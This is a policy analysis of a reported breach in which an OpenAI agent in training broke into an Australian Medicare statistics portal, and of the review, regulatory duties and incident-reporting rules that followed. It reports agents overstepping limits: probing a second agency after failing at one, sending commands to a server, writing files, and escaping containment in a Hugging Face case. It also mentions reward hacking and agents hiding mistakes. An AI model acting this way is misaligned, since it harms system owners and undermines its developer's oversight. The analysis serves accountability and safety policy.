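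At the hearing, the company said it would now report data security incidents immediately, and would use an "immediate intervention" system if it found its agents capable of unauthorised actions. It also said it had substantially increased the share of its computing power spent on improving alignment, to what Kwon called a "low double-digit percentage".

Faster reporting would address only part of the delay in the Medicare case, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and document the breach and another 29 to report it. A company cannot report a breach until it knows about it, so the intervention system is the more important promise if it works. Its value depends on how quickly OpenAI can spot an agent misbehaving among billions of runs, which outsiders cannot readily check.

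Kwon also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, because other people might use AI agents to attack them on purpose. The advice was awkward coming from OpenAI, but it was good, because a criminal's agent can find the same weaknesses as an agent researching medical spending.

Anthropic also had reason to search its records. Harvey and Youssef reported in *'Never bring a knife to a gunfight'* that it and OpenAI had revealed within days of each other that their models had hacked other organisations. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that the company had found no unauthorised interaction with Australian government systems, "and we have looked". That is useful evidence, but it rests on a company's search of its own records. OpenAI could have given the same answer in July, before it reviewed its June runs.

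Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Jeffrey Bleich, Anthropic's international special envoy, said some of the risks "are no longer theoretical" and that safeguards needed to advance with the technology. When the committee raised copyright, he said it would be "technically impossible" to obtain agreements for all the content that companies use to train AI models. That answer is hard to reconcile with Albanese's July promise on artists' and journalists' work.

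### Was the agent "rogue"?

Many reports called the agent "rogue". Coverage of the Hugging Face incident had already used the word, and SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* put it in quotation marks in its headline. The word affects who seems to be at fault, because a rogue employee acts against an employer's wishes, so the employer can look like another victim.

Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objected to the phrase "going rogue" in comments on the Hugging Face case collected by the Science Media Centre. He said it suggests that a system has developed "a mind or motive of its own", which had not happened. The same objection applies to the Medicare breach. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it kept pursuing the information after a person would have recognised that a website was off limits.

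Developers can influence most of the known causes of this kind of behaviour. In its August advice, ASD listed over-optimisation (pursuing a goal too single-mindedly), ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the reasons agents take unsafe or unexpected actions. OpenAI's explanation of its incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is similar. It has sections on "difficult tasks without a safe exit", on how far safeguards covered OpenAI's internal evaluations, and on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developer wanted. OpenAI chose those tasks, scoring methods and safeguards.

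News reports also differed on the agent's safeguards. CNA wrote that a rogue model "bypassed safeguards during training", whereas Information Age reported that the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models. Both could be true, since an agent might get around one restriction while others were missing. But CNA's account suggests that OpenAI's protections failed, rather than that the company was running the agent without some of them.

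The word "rogue" still has some merit, because no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to break in or wanted it to. Kwon told the committee that an agent had been "used in an accidental way". That is a fair description of the company's intentions but too mild for the agent's behaviour. After failing at one government agency, the agent went to another, found a weakness, used it and created a test file. Those steps look much more like a deliberate search than an accident, whether or not the agent had anything resembling a motive.

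PM&C's reviewers use the term "misaligned behaviour", which is more accurate than "rogue" because it means that the agent departed from what people intended, without implying that it had turned against them. Neither term settles who was responsible. In 2012, for example, Britain's financial regulator fined the bank UBS £29.7 million because its weak controls had allowed a rogue trader to lose US$2.3 billion on trades the bank had not wanted.

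## What did the government's review find and recommend?

The rapid review found that OpenAI had disclosed the breach too slowly and in the wrong way, and that the government's procedures for cyber incidents did not suit the case. Some of its 18 recommendations would change how agencies work, but on compulsory incident reporting and criminal law it recommended only that the government consider its options.

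### Who ran the review

PM&C led the review and released its *Terms of Reference* on 24 September, the day Albanese disclosed the breach. Under those terms, PM&C was to work with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, ASD, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The Office of AI also took part, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on the ministers' November media release.

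The main question was whether Australia's laws, governance and information sharing were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. The reviewers had to make recommendations on:

- the reporting of AI-driven incidents and of security flaws that AI finds, including which cases are serious enough to report;
- how government agencies share information and when they alert more senior people;
- what AI firms should tell the government, and how they should cooperate during an incident;
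- whether current offences, penalties and enforcement do enough to deter AI-driven incidents;
- how to protect government networks.

The reviewers used the Medicare breach mainly as a test case for examining preparedness more broadly. The review's terms of reference did not ask them to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether particular officials had performed badly.

Several of the bodies involved were reviewing their own conduct, including Services Australia, which had been slow to read OpenAI's email and pass it on. Their officials knew the facts and had access to the records, which helps explain how they finished in less than seven weeks. But they also had an interest in how the report described them. The executive summary criticises processes rather than any named agency, and it calls Australia's existing approach to cyber security "world-leading", a claim for which an outside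 reviewer might have wanted evidence.

The national audit office, ANAO, reports to Parliament and can examine such things more independently. In 2024 it examined how Services Australia and the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC managed cyber incidents. Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations and AUSTRAC to nine. ANAO also reported that, in their own assessments, 82 per cent of the main government departments and agencies said they had an incident response plan. That figure has limits because, as the Medicare case shows, an agency can have a plan that doesn't fit the incident it faces.

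The review was also not politically neutral. Albanese had promised mandatory AI standards in July, and his own department then ran the review, whose terms said it would inform those standards. A finding that AI companies needed no new rules would have been surprising. The reviewers' criticisms of the government are more persuasive, because officials had little to gain from making them.

On 10 November the government released the recommendations but withheld the findings and the full report, according to the Guardian in Bot Mutiny. PM&C has since published the full report, although the exact date is unclear. People who reacted to the plan that day could therefore read the recommendations but not the reasoning behind them.

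### OpenAI's disclosure

The reviewers judged the "initial timeliness and method of disclosure" inadequate but said OpenAI had since dealt constructively with the government. PM&C wrote in the report that Australia "expects and should demand major improvements" in how AI companies report incidents.

This finding is not in much doubt, because OpenAI concedes it. According to Bot Mutiny, Guardian Australia reported in October that the company had used AI to help write its email to Services Australia. That is not wrong in itself, but it adds to the impression that OpenAI treated the notice as routine correspondence.

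The reviewers were more interested in why the government depended on that email. Because developers know their own models best, the reviewers recommended basing the government's approach on cooperation with them, backed by requirements to share information promptly and in detail. But companies cooperate best when they expect help, and have a reason to say less if they expect punishment. The reviewers wanted collaboration and accountability to "work together" and proposed measures for both.

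The reviewers also expected more incidents. According to the executive summary, even the companies building advanced AI do not know the full extent of its risks, and later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about similar cases abroad showed that the Medicare breach was not a one-off. Expecting more incidents is reasonable, particularly as the Medicare breach was discovered only through a search of old records.

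### The government's response

The review's main finding about the government was that its procedures were built for malicious attacks and did not suit a novel incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so the government did not consider its wider implications for policy, regulation and strategy early on.

Staff who receive a report of a break-in usually want to know who did it, what they took and whether they are still inside. In this case an American company had admitted responsibility, no personal information seemed to be missing, and the intruder had apparently left nearly three months earlier. By those measures the incident was minor. It mattered because an AI agent had broken in while doing ordinary research, and a procedure that ranks incidents by damage would give that fact little weight.

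Albanese made a similar distinction in November. He called the breach minor for people's privacy but said "that doesn't mean that it wasn't a serious issue", according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny.

The reviewers concluded that technical agencies, other agencies involved in the response and the National Cyber Security Coordinator should share information more readily, so that decision makers hear quickly about incidents of significant public interest. This would probably have helped in September. However, it would also add work, because agencies deal with many reports and most do not need a minister's attention. Government bodies made 31 per cent of the cyber incident reports that ASD received in 2022–23, according to ANAO. Agencies could limit the extra work with a simple rule that staff alert the Coordinator whenever an AI system appears to have acted without a person directing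 the intrusion, however little damage it did.

### What accepting the recommendations commits the government to

In their November media release, ministers accepted the recommendations and said that work on them had already begun. The strength of that commitment depends on the verb in each recommendation. If a recommendation is to "consider" a measure, the government can look at it, reject it and still have done what it promised.

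The table lists the main recommendations by subject. Verbs in quotation marks are the reviewers' own. The entries on the AI Safety Institute, crisis plans and agencies' own security follow the summary in EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

| Subject | Recommendation | What accepting it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with AI firms | "Strengthen" the exchange of information with frontier developers | More contact than now, with no minimum |
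| OpenAI's Australian task force | "Engage with" it and similar initiatives | Taking part in discussions |
| Staff exchanges with AI firms | "Explore" secondments and technical placements | Looking into the idea |
| AI firms' work in Australia | "Continue to encourage" research, training and safety activities | Keeping an existing policy |
| Incident reporting | "Consider" making it mandatory and time-bound | Deciding whether to require it |
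| Help for those who report | "Explore options", such as legal protections | Examining the options |
| Criminal law | "Consider" options for reform | A study by the Attorney-General's Department |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Consider what capacity it needs | An assessment, with no promise of money |
| National crisis plans | Consider how AI affects each hazard, then report | Findings and proposed changes by the end of 2026 |
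| Agencies' own security | Train staff, improve basic defences and expose fewer systems to the internet | Practical changes within agencies |

**Cooperation with AI firms.** The proposal for staff exchanges could be one of the more useful ones. Few officials have worked on frontier models, and six months at a developer would help them judge whether the company's explanation of an incident makes sense. But exchanges could also create conflicts of interest. An engineer on loan from OpenAI might learn how the government plans to regulate the company, and an official who hopes for a job there might treat it leniently. The government could manage these conflicts by keeping exchange staff away from enforcement, as long as it sets that rule before the first placement.

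The reviewers hoped that AI companies' work in Australia would give the country leverage over them. A company with laboratories and staff in Australia has more to lose if it defies the regulator, but it also gains leverage over the government, which has more to lose if the company leaves.

**Reporting.** The advice on mandatory reporting gives misaligned behaviour and "agentic cyber incidents" (those in which an AI agent takes the actions) as examples of what to report. EconoTimes noted that the advice sets no start date.

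The reviewers also advised making reporting easier, including for near misses. They probably had in mind cases like the agent's failed attempt on the AIHW, just before it got into the Medicare portal. A company would have little reason to voluntarily report a failure that did no harm if the government could use the report against it. The reviewers therefore suggested protections like Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government can do with information that an organisation shares about a cyber incident. These would cover disclosures by AI developers "and others", so they might also help employees or outside researchers who notice a problem.

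The reviewers made a general case for regulating developers and called for international cooperation to strengthen standards and oversight. They also advised assessing the AI Safety Institute's needs, since it can't do much research or testing without enough specialists and computing power. The assessment is a sensible first step, but the government would still have to fund the staff and computing the institute needs.

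**Criminal law.** The Attorney-General's Department is to consult the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs and others on two possible changes. Parliament could introduce criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. It could also create an offence that applies when a model does harm and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm" (as quoted by Bot Mutiny). The recommendation joins the two with "and/or", so the department could support both changes, either or neither. Accepting the recommendation commits the government to the consultation but not to either change.

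**Crisis planning.** The reviewers argued that AI will change the likelihood, severity and consequences of many hazards, not only cyberattacks. Australia's national crisis framework assigns different hazards to different agencies, and each agency would have to reconsider its risks and plans. For example, an energy agency might ask what would happen if an AI agent interfered with the software that balances the electricity grid, and whether anyone would recognise the cause in time.

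The end-of-year deadline makes this commitment easy to check, but it gave agencies only about seven weeks from 10 November. Agencies can probably identify the obvious gaps in that time, but they can't also rewrite the plans and practise them. The recommendation requires them to report only their findings and proposed changes by the deadline.

### Government cyber security

The reviewers considered whether agencies were preparing for threats to get much worse as AI improves. They concluded that the usual fundamentals still matter, and that agencies should also use AI for defence. They wanted agencies to get rid of old technology, connect fewer systems to the internet and move data into secure, centralised environments.

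Much of this was already official advice. Before the review began, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warned agencies that frontier AI makes known flaws, old systems and poor security habits more dangerous, and called the result a "vulnerability storm". Getting agencies to act on the advice is harder than giving it, because replacing an old system is expensive, may interrupt a service people rely on, and seldom looks urgent until something goes wrong.

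The reviewers went beyond older advice on one point, saying that agencies should assess how autonomous threats may change which systems come under attack. The Medicare breach is a good example. EconoTimes reported that the agent was looking for figures on government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Few criminals or foreign spies would want that information, so an agency that protects its systems according to their value to an enemy would reasonably have put a statistics website low on its list. But an AI agent may go after any system that seems to contain the answer it needs.

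The breach also shows why exposure to the internet matters. According to Information Age, OpenAI explained in its email that its model had sent commands through the portal's public reporting tool and the server had run them. A server that builds reports on request has to process what visitors send, so an intruder can try to manipulate it through those requests. A website that only serves finished files gives an intruder far fewer ways in. Services Australia needs to keep public statistics online, but it could publish them as plain files and keep unpublished material on a separate system.

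That separation might have limited the damage in June. OpenAI described one small test file, but Services Australia said the agent had written "files" to an internal server, according to EconoTimes' summary. If the agency's description is right, the agent used the public website to get into a system that outsiders were not meant to reach.

Centralising data is a less obvious improvement because a successful intruder could reach much more at once. The reviewers' preference for it still makes sense, since a few well-defended systems are easier to watch and update than hundreds of neglected ones, but the benefit depends on strict limits on what each user or program can open.

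The most capable AI tools for defence come from the companies that Australia plans to regulate, which complicates their use. In its September apology, OpenAI offered to help strengthen the country's cyber defences. The government would probably be unwise to refuse, since attackers will use similar tools, but it should avoid depending on a supplier so heavily that penalising the company would mean losing its own protection.

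Other official guidance explains in more detail what faster defence would involve. *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website, warns that attackers can combine several lesser flaws to do serious harm, which undermines the common practice of fixing the most serious flaws first and leaving the rest for later. It also advises organisations to put a named executive in charge of AI-related risks and to tolerate short outages so that staff can install fixes sooner. An hour's outage would matter much more for the system that pays welfare benefits than for a statistics portal.

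### The September technology stocktake

The government acted on old technology without waiting for the reviewers. In September, less than a week after Albanese disclosed the breach, it issued an order to departments that was meant to check outdated systems and retire vulnerable ones faster, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026).

A stocktake is a necessary start, because a department cannot fix or replace a system it has forgotten it owns. How much safer it makes the government will depend on how many systems departments then switch off or replace, and whether they get the money to do so. The public may not learn much about the results, since a detailed list of the government's weakest systems would be very useful to attackers. The government could still publish totals, such as how many outdated systems it has found and how many it has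 retired.

### Where the announced duties go further

On 10 November the government published cautious recommendations about AI companies and announced a much less cautious plan the same day. The difference is clearest on incident reporting. The reviewers asked the government to consider making it mandatory, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported that Australia will require AI companies to report hacks.

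The plan is firmer than the recommendation but vaguer. The reviewers specified misaligned behaviour, which could include an agent that ignores its instructions without breaking into anything. The announced duty is to notify the government rapidly of "incidents", which Parliament could define broadly or narrowly. If Parliament counted only successful hacks, the duty would not cover many of the early warnings the reviewers wanted.

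The new regulator is also an addition, since the executive summary calls for consequences but does not mention a new body to impose them. The summary does not propose that companies maintain security controls throughout development, allow independent evaluation or publish safety frameworks, which are all among the six duties. The Medicare breach may have made these measures easier to announce, but the summary does not explain why the government chose them.

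It is somewhat unclear how firm the six duties are. Albanese said that legislation would set the standards, but the Guardian, in Bot Mutiny's paraphrase, described the duties as obligations the government "would consider". Until the bill settles the matter, the duties are best read as a stated intention whose details could change.

The duties would apply to AI companies, not government agencies. They might have led OpenAI to report the breach in August, but they would not have made Services Australia open the email sooner or tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator about it. Those improvements depend on agencies carrying out the review's less publicised recommendations. Ministers can order agencies to do this without waiting for Parliament, and the audit office could later check whether they have.

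## Which companies would be covered, and what would they have to do?

The six duties would bind frontier AI companies, but the government has not written the legal definition that decides which companies those are. As EconoTimes summarises the plan, each of them would have to:

1. maintain security controls during development and deployment;
2. take responsibility for managing serious risks from its models;
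3. permit independent evaluations;
4. report incidents quickly;
5. publish safety and security frameworks;
6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

Evaluation and reporting would give outsiders information about a company's models. The duties on risk, security and frameworks concern what the company does itself, and the government has published little about them beyond listing them. Most of what follows about their content is therefore inference from how AI developers already work.

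### Managing serious risks

White describes this duty as one to "conduct risk assessments", whereas EconoTimes says companies would have to manage the risks. A company could meet a duty to assess risks by writing a careful document and then carrying on as before, while a duty to manage them would require it to reduce them.

A developer's risk assessment usually begins with a threat model, a description of a specific harm and how it could come about. Staff then test whether the AI model has the abilities that the harm requires. For hacking, they might set up servers with known flaws and count how many the model breaks into. They switch off its safeguards for this test because they can't measure the skill of a model that refuses to try. Then they turn the safeguards on, test again, and give the results to a senior person who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

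Developers have tended to do most of this shortly before they release a model. That would have been too late in June, because the agent got into the Medicare statistics portal during training or evaluation. A single assessment at the start would not be enough either, because PM&C's reviewers expect advanced systems to keep showing behaviour that is "difficult to predict, monitor and control". The bill could require a new assessment before a model gets access to the internet, before staff use it for their own work, and whenever its abilities increase sharply.

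The word "serious" will need a definition. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework concentrates on harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Medicare breach did far less harm than that. If Parliament set the threshold that high, a company could comply fully with this duty and never consider the kind of incident that prompted the plan. If the threshold were very low, there could be too many incidents to study each in depth. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account that counts tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour by frontier companies' products. A sensible middle course would be to treat some kinds of behaviour as serious whatever the damage, such as an agent breaking into a system that nobody told it to enter.

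Britain has the same gap. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put defining "the harms and acceptable risks" first among ten gaps in British AI regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published eight days after Albanese's announcement.

A regulator could check the dates on an assessment to see whether the company finished it before making the decision it was meant to inform. The regulator could also ask for the raw test results and check whether warning signs led to a new assessment. OpenAI had several such signs before its agent broke into Hugging Face.

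### Security controls during development and deployment

Xinhua paraphrased Albanese as saying that companies would have to maintain security controls across "all stages" of development and deployment. The controls would need to protect at least the model's weights, the environments where the company trains and tests it, and the agent's connection to the internet.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Companies can restrict which staff have access, encrypt the files and limit how fast data leaves their servers. With a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy that terabyte over the network, which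 gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

Training environments need protection against intruders, who could tamper with the data or steal the weights, and against the model escaping, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face case. The usual precautions are to keep the environment separate from the company's other systems, to leave no passwords or access keys where the model can find them, and to hire specialists to test whether a model could escape.

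Internet access is the hardest of these to control, because agents often need it. A common method is to let an agent visit only approved websites. That might not have helped in June, since a developer would probably approve a government site that publishes Medicare statistics for research on medical spending. The agent's visit was legitimate until it sent commands to the server. A developer could instead have software inspect each request and block anything that looks like an attack, though such filters make mistakes. Or it could train the agent on saved copies of websites, which would have kept it off the live server. But a saved copy can't respond as a real site does, so the agent would learn less about using the web.

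OpenAI has chosen to monitor its agents more closely. Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary committee in October that staff can now stop training if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This is better than finding out in August, but even with this monitoring, staff would have had at most an hour, and probably much less, to prevent the June breach.

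A regulator could test such a system instead of relying on the company's description. With the company's agreement, it could put a deliberately flawed decoy website where an agent might find it during training, then measure how long staff took to respond. It could also check how long the company keeps its logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it still had the records of its June runs, so a minimum period for keeping logs would be a cheap and useful rule.

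### Published safety and security frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train further, use or release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published frameworks voluntarily for several years. They differ in detail, but most contain:

- the harms the company tracks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
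- thresholds, which describe the level of ability at which each harm becomes a realistic worry;
- the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold, and how often staff run them;
- the safeguards and security that the company must have in place at each threshold;
- who makes the final decision, and how the company can change the document.

A cyber threshold, for example, might be that a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-defended software without human help. Once tests suggest that a model can do this, the framework might require limits on who may use it and stronger protection for its weights.

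A weakness of these documents is that each company writes its own and can revise it. OpenAI's 2025 version allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A duty only to publish would not change this, and could make things worse by encouraging companies to promise less, since smaller promises are easier to keep. The bill would achieve much more if it also set minimum contents for the frameworks and required companies to follow them.

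With those two additions, a regulator could compare the document with what the company did. If a framework promises a test every three months, for example, the regulator could check whether the company has the results. White mentions "ongoing" disclosures, which suggests that companies would have to keep their frameworks up to date. Companies would probably need permission to leave some details out of the public version, since a full account of how a company protects its weights would help someone trying to steal them.

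Any framework should cover the internal use of models separately. The British committee listed controls on "internal deployment, training, and enforceable containment" as a separate gap from evidence about safety before release. A framework that applied only to products would not have covered the agent in the Medicare case.

### Keeping up with new standards

The sixth duty is the most open-ended, because companies would be agreeing to rules that do not exist yet. It fits the approach the government outlined in July. *From Principles to Power Points*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, called that approach "a deliberately flexible model" that can keep pace with change.

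In Australia, Parliament normally passes an Act with the general duties and lets a minister or regulator write the detailed rules in legislative instruments, which either house can strike down. Ministers can change an instrument in weeks, whereas amending an Act takes months or longer. That speed suits AI, but it means the instruments could matter more than the Act. A company reading the bill in early 2027 might learn that it must have "adequate" security but little about what counts as adequate.

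### Who is a frontier AI company?

The government describes the companies it would cover as developers of the most technologically advanced models, which is a relative standard. A model that leads the field this year may be ordinary in 18 months, though it will be just as good at hacking. Read literally, the description would release the model's developer from the duties at about the time many more companies could build something similar. Parliament will need a firmer test, and there are four main candidates.

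**Computing power.** The European Union and California both use thresholds of this kind. A common estimate of the number of calculations needed to train a language model is

6 × (number of weights in use) × (number of tokens of training data),

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A company can work this out before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the duties apply. No other test has that advantage. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a fixed number slowly stops matching the danger.

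**Capability.** Parliament could instead cover any model that scores high enough on tests of hacking, biology or working without human help. This option comes closest to addressing the concern, which is what models can do. But someone would have to choose the tests and keep them up to date, and a company would not know whether it was covered until it had built the model.

A revenue test is easy to apply and spares start-ups, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's AI is. Safe Superintelligence, an American laboratory founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

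The law could apply to **a named list** of companies chosen by a minister. Australia's 2021 news media bargaining code, for example, binds only the digital platforms that the Treasurer names. In its first years the Treasurer named none, because Google and Meta made deals with publishers to avoid being named. A list makes clear who is covered, but it invites lobbying and can miss new companies.

The choice matters most for companies unlike OpenAI. The table shows how each test would probably treat them if Parliament used it alone.

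| Test | Developers of open-weight models | Smaller laboratories | Firms that build on others' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Covered if the training run is large enough | Mostly exempt | Exempt, unless the original training counts too |
| Capability | Covered if the model scores highly | Covered once they catch up | Covered if the modified model scores highly |
| Revenue | May escape, since free downloads earn little | Exempt | Large firms covered even if they train nothing |
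| Named list | Covered if named | Exempt until someone adds them | Exempt unless named |

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights. The British committee warned that such models raise concerns about "different uncontrolled harms", and it wanted stronger safeguards for "irreversible release". Once people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw the model, monitor its use or correct a fault in every copy. Most of the six duties would therefore have to apply before release. Protecting the weights from theft makes little sense after a company has given them away, but assessing the risks and controlling the training environment matter even more than they do for other models.

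Firms that build on other companies' models are a much larger group. An Australian start-up that pays to use an OpenAI model through the internet never holds the weights, so it could not secure them, and giving it the same duties as OpenAI would be unreasonable. But a firm that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. Retraining the model in the example above on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ calculations, one twenty-thousandth of the number used to train it originally. That could be enough to stop it refusing harmful requests, yet it would fall below any plausible computing threshold. It would probably be fairest for each duty to fall on whoever controls the thing it protects.

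A combination would work better than any of the four alone. Companies using computing power above a set threshold could be covered automatically, and the regulator could add others whose models show dangerous abilities. Parliament would also have to decide whether the test applies to models or companies. If one large model were enough for the duties to cover everything a company trained, the company would have no reason to argue about whether a particular prototype counted.

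### Would the duties have covered the June breach?

The agent that entered the Medicare statistics portal was a prototype in training, according to CNA. OpenAI had not released it anywhere and was presumably running it on servers overseas, though the company does sell ChatGPT to Australians. Whether the duties would have applied depends on what "operating in Australia" means, and the phrase can be read in at least four ways.

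| What the duties attach to | The June breach | The same agent breaks into an American website |
|---|---|---|
| The company, once it does business in Australia | Covered | Covered |
| Models offered to Australians | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Training and other work done in Australia | Not covered | Not covered |
| Conduct anywhere that affects Australia | Covered | Not covered |

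The announcement supports the company-wide reading but does not settle it. Albanese spoke of companies operating in Australia, not products sold there, and he included all stages of development. Frontier companies do most of their development overseas, so a duty limited to work in Australia would leave out most of what he described. It would also be strange to justify a law by citing a breach it would not have covered. EconoTimes refers to companies "seeking to operate" in the country, which suggests that a company would have to run its whole business safely as a condition of serving Australian customers.

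The parliamentary committee, however, has backed a narrower approach. In its October letter to Albanese, it recommended that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, Xinhua reported. Its final report again proposed conditions on companies that train advanced models in the country, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Such conditions are easier to enforce because the government has leverage over a company that wants to build there, but they would not cover a model trained elsewhere. The committee also noted the proposed AI safety regulator, and the committee's recommendations are not law, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* pointed out in late November.

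Covering only conduct that affects Australia would be a workable compromise for punishing a company after an incident, but it would work badly for prevention. Nobody at OpenAI knew the agent would reach an Australian server, and a regulator that had to wait for an Australian victim could not inspect the company's controls beforehand. The agent that broke into Hugging Face could just as easily have attacked a Sydney company, and the same precautions would have been needed.

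The federal Parliament can make laws about foreign corporations and events outside Australia, which should allow it to choose the company-wide reading. But courts presume that an Act applies only within the country unless its wording shows otherwise. The Privacy Act, one useful precedent, covers what a foreign organisation does overseas if it carries on business in Australia. In 2016 the Federal Court held that Valve, which sells computer games online, carried on business in Australia even though it ran its operations from the United States. OpenAI would almost certainly meet that test.

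To be sure of covering a breach like June's, the bill would have to:

- apply the duties to conduct outside Australia;
- define "model" to include prototypes and models that only the company's staff use;
- start the security duty when training begins, rather than when the company releases a product;
- bind the parent company that trains the models as well as any subsidiary that sells them to Australians;
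- require controls on what agents can do to other people's computers.

Even with all of these, a laboratory with no Australian customers, staff or servers would not be covered, though its agents could still reach every public Australian website. Parliament could cover such a laboratory by adding a rule for any developer whose model breaks into an Australian system. The rule would be hard to enforce against a company with no assets or business in Australia, but it would at least let the government bring a case if the company later wanted to do business there.

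## How would mandatory incident reporting work?

The government has said that frontier AI companies will have to notify it rapidly of incidents. It has not said what counts as an incident, how soon companies must report one, or which office they must notify. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* places the duty within the legislation for the Australian Standards for AI, so the bill should settle these points. Albanese did not answer directly when asked on 10 November whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny.

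The idea of mandatory incident reporting predates the announcement. On 18 September, about a day before the Prime Minister's office learned of the Medicare breach, ABC journalist cmwlsn (2026) wrote in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that the proposed national rules could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents.

Two of the rapid review's recommendations deal with reporting. Recommendation 3 refers to "AI safety reporting", which is broader than incident reporting because it could include regular reports on how models behave in tests. Recommendation 4 aims to make people more willing to report incidents and near misses, for example by giving them legal protection. Neither proposes a deadline.

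### Why OpenAI had no duty to report

Australia has three main laws on reporting cyber incidents and data breaches. None of them obliged OpenAI to tell anyone about the Medicare breach.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | The organisation responsible for a critical asset, such as a power grid or major hospital | A cyber incident affecting that asset | 12 hours after becoming aware of it if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 hours |
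| Notifiable data breaches scheme, in the Privacy Act 1988 | The organisation that holds the personal information | A breach likely to cause someone serious harm | As soon as practicable, with up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach |
| Cyber Security Act 2024 | Businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million, and those responsible for critical assets | A ransomware or extortion payment | 72 hours after making the payment or learning of it |

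The critical infrastructure law puts the duty to report on whoever runs the affected system. OpenAI did not run the Medicare statistics portal, and that law generally excludes assets the federal government owns. The data breach scheme did not apply because the agent does not appear to have reached personal information, and because Services Australia, not OpenAI, held whatever was on the server. Nobody demanded or paid a ransom, so the 2024 Act did not apply either.

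These laws place the duty on the victim because intruders do not usually report themselves. An AI developer whose agent breaks into a system is different because it has a known address, keeps detailed records of what the agent did, and may be willing to report the intrusion. It may also be the only party that knows about the intrusion, as OpenAI was until September, in which case the victim cannot report it.

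OpenAI has since promised to report such incidents immediately. In Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, Des Viranna of Altis Consulting welcomed the commitments but pointed out that they came "only when a parliament asked for them". Britain also relies on voluntary cooperation, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that this does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. A legal duty would at least apply equally to companies that had made no promise or no longer wanted to keep one.

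### Which events would count?

Parliament could define an incident by the harm it does, by unauthorised access to someone's system, or by misaligned behaviour, even if it causes no harm. The choice would greatly affect which events must be reported.

| Event | Harm | Unauthorised access | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries and fails to get non-public data from the AIHW | No | Only if attempts count | Yes |
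| An agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| An agent breaks a rule inside a sealed test and affects nobody outside | No | No | Yes |
| A criminal uses a model to steal patient records | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since the user intended it and the developer did not |

A definition based on harm is the easiest to defend to companies, but it would probably not have covered the breach that prompted the plan. The OECD calls an event an AI "incident" if it leads to harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could. If Australia adopted only the first definition, a company could argue that an agent reading unpublished statistics had harmed no one.

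Unauthorised access is a clearer test, and Australian computer crime law already uses the concept. News coverage has tended to assume this test, as in The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). But the test would not cover an agent that deletes a customer's files using access the customer gave it, or one that hides its mistakes from the people checking its work.

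The term "misaligned behaviour" covers those cases and many trivial ones. It includes a model ignoring a request to keep its answer under 200 words, because that departs from what the user intended. Companies reasonably object that they can't comply with a definition this vague, and that cautious lawyers would report everything. If companies sent 20,000 reports a year, officials would receive about 80 every working day, and a report of the next Medicare breach could easily go unread.

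Parliament could answer both objections by requiring two kinds of report. A company would send an urgent notice when an agent gets into an outside system without permission, causes serious harm, or escapes the environment meant to contain it. Everything else would go into a regular summary with the number of cases of each type and a few detailed examples. The AIHW attempt would appear in the summary, where it would be useful if three other agents had tried the same thing that quarter. The bill could list the urgent events and let the regulator add to the list, which is more predictable than asking each company to decide what seems important.

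Most incidents will happen outside Australia. A reporting duty limited to incidents with Australian victims would not have required OpenAI to report that its agent broke into Hugging Face, even though that incident was a better warning to Australia than most domestic ones would be. A short notice of serious incidents abroad would take a company little work, especially if Australia accepted copies of the reports it already sends to other governments.

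### When should the clock start?

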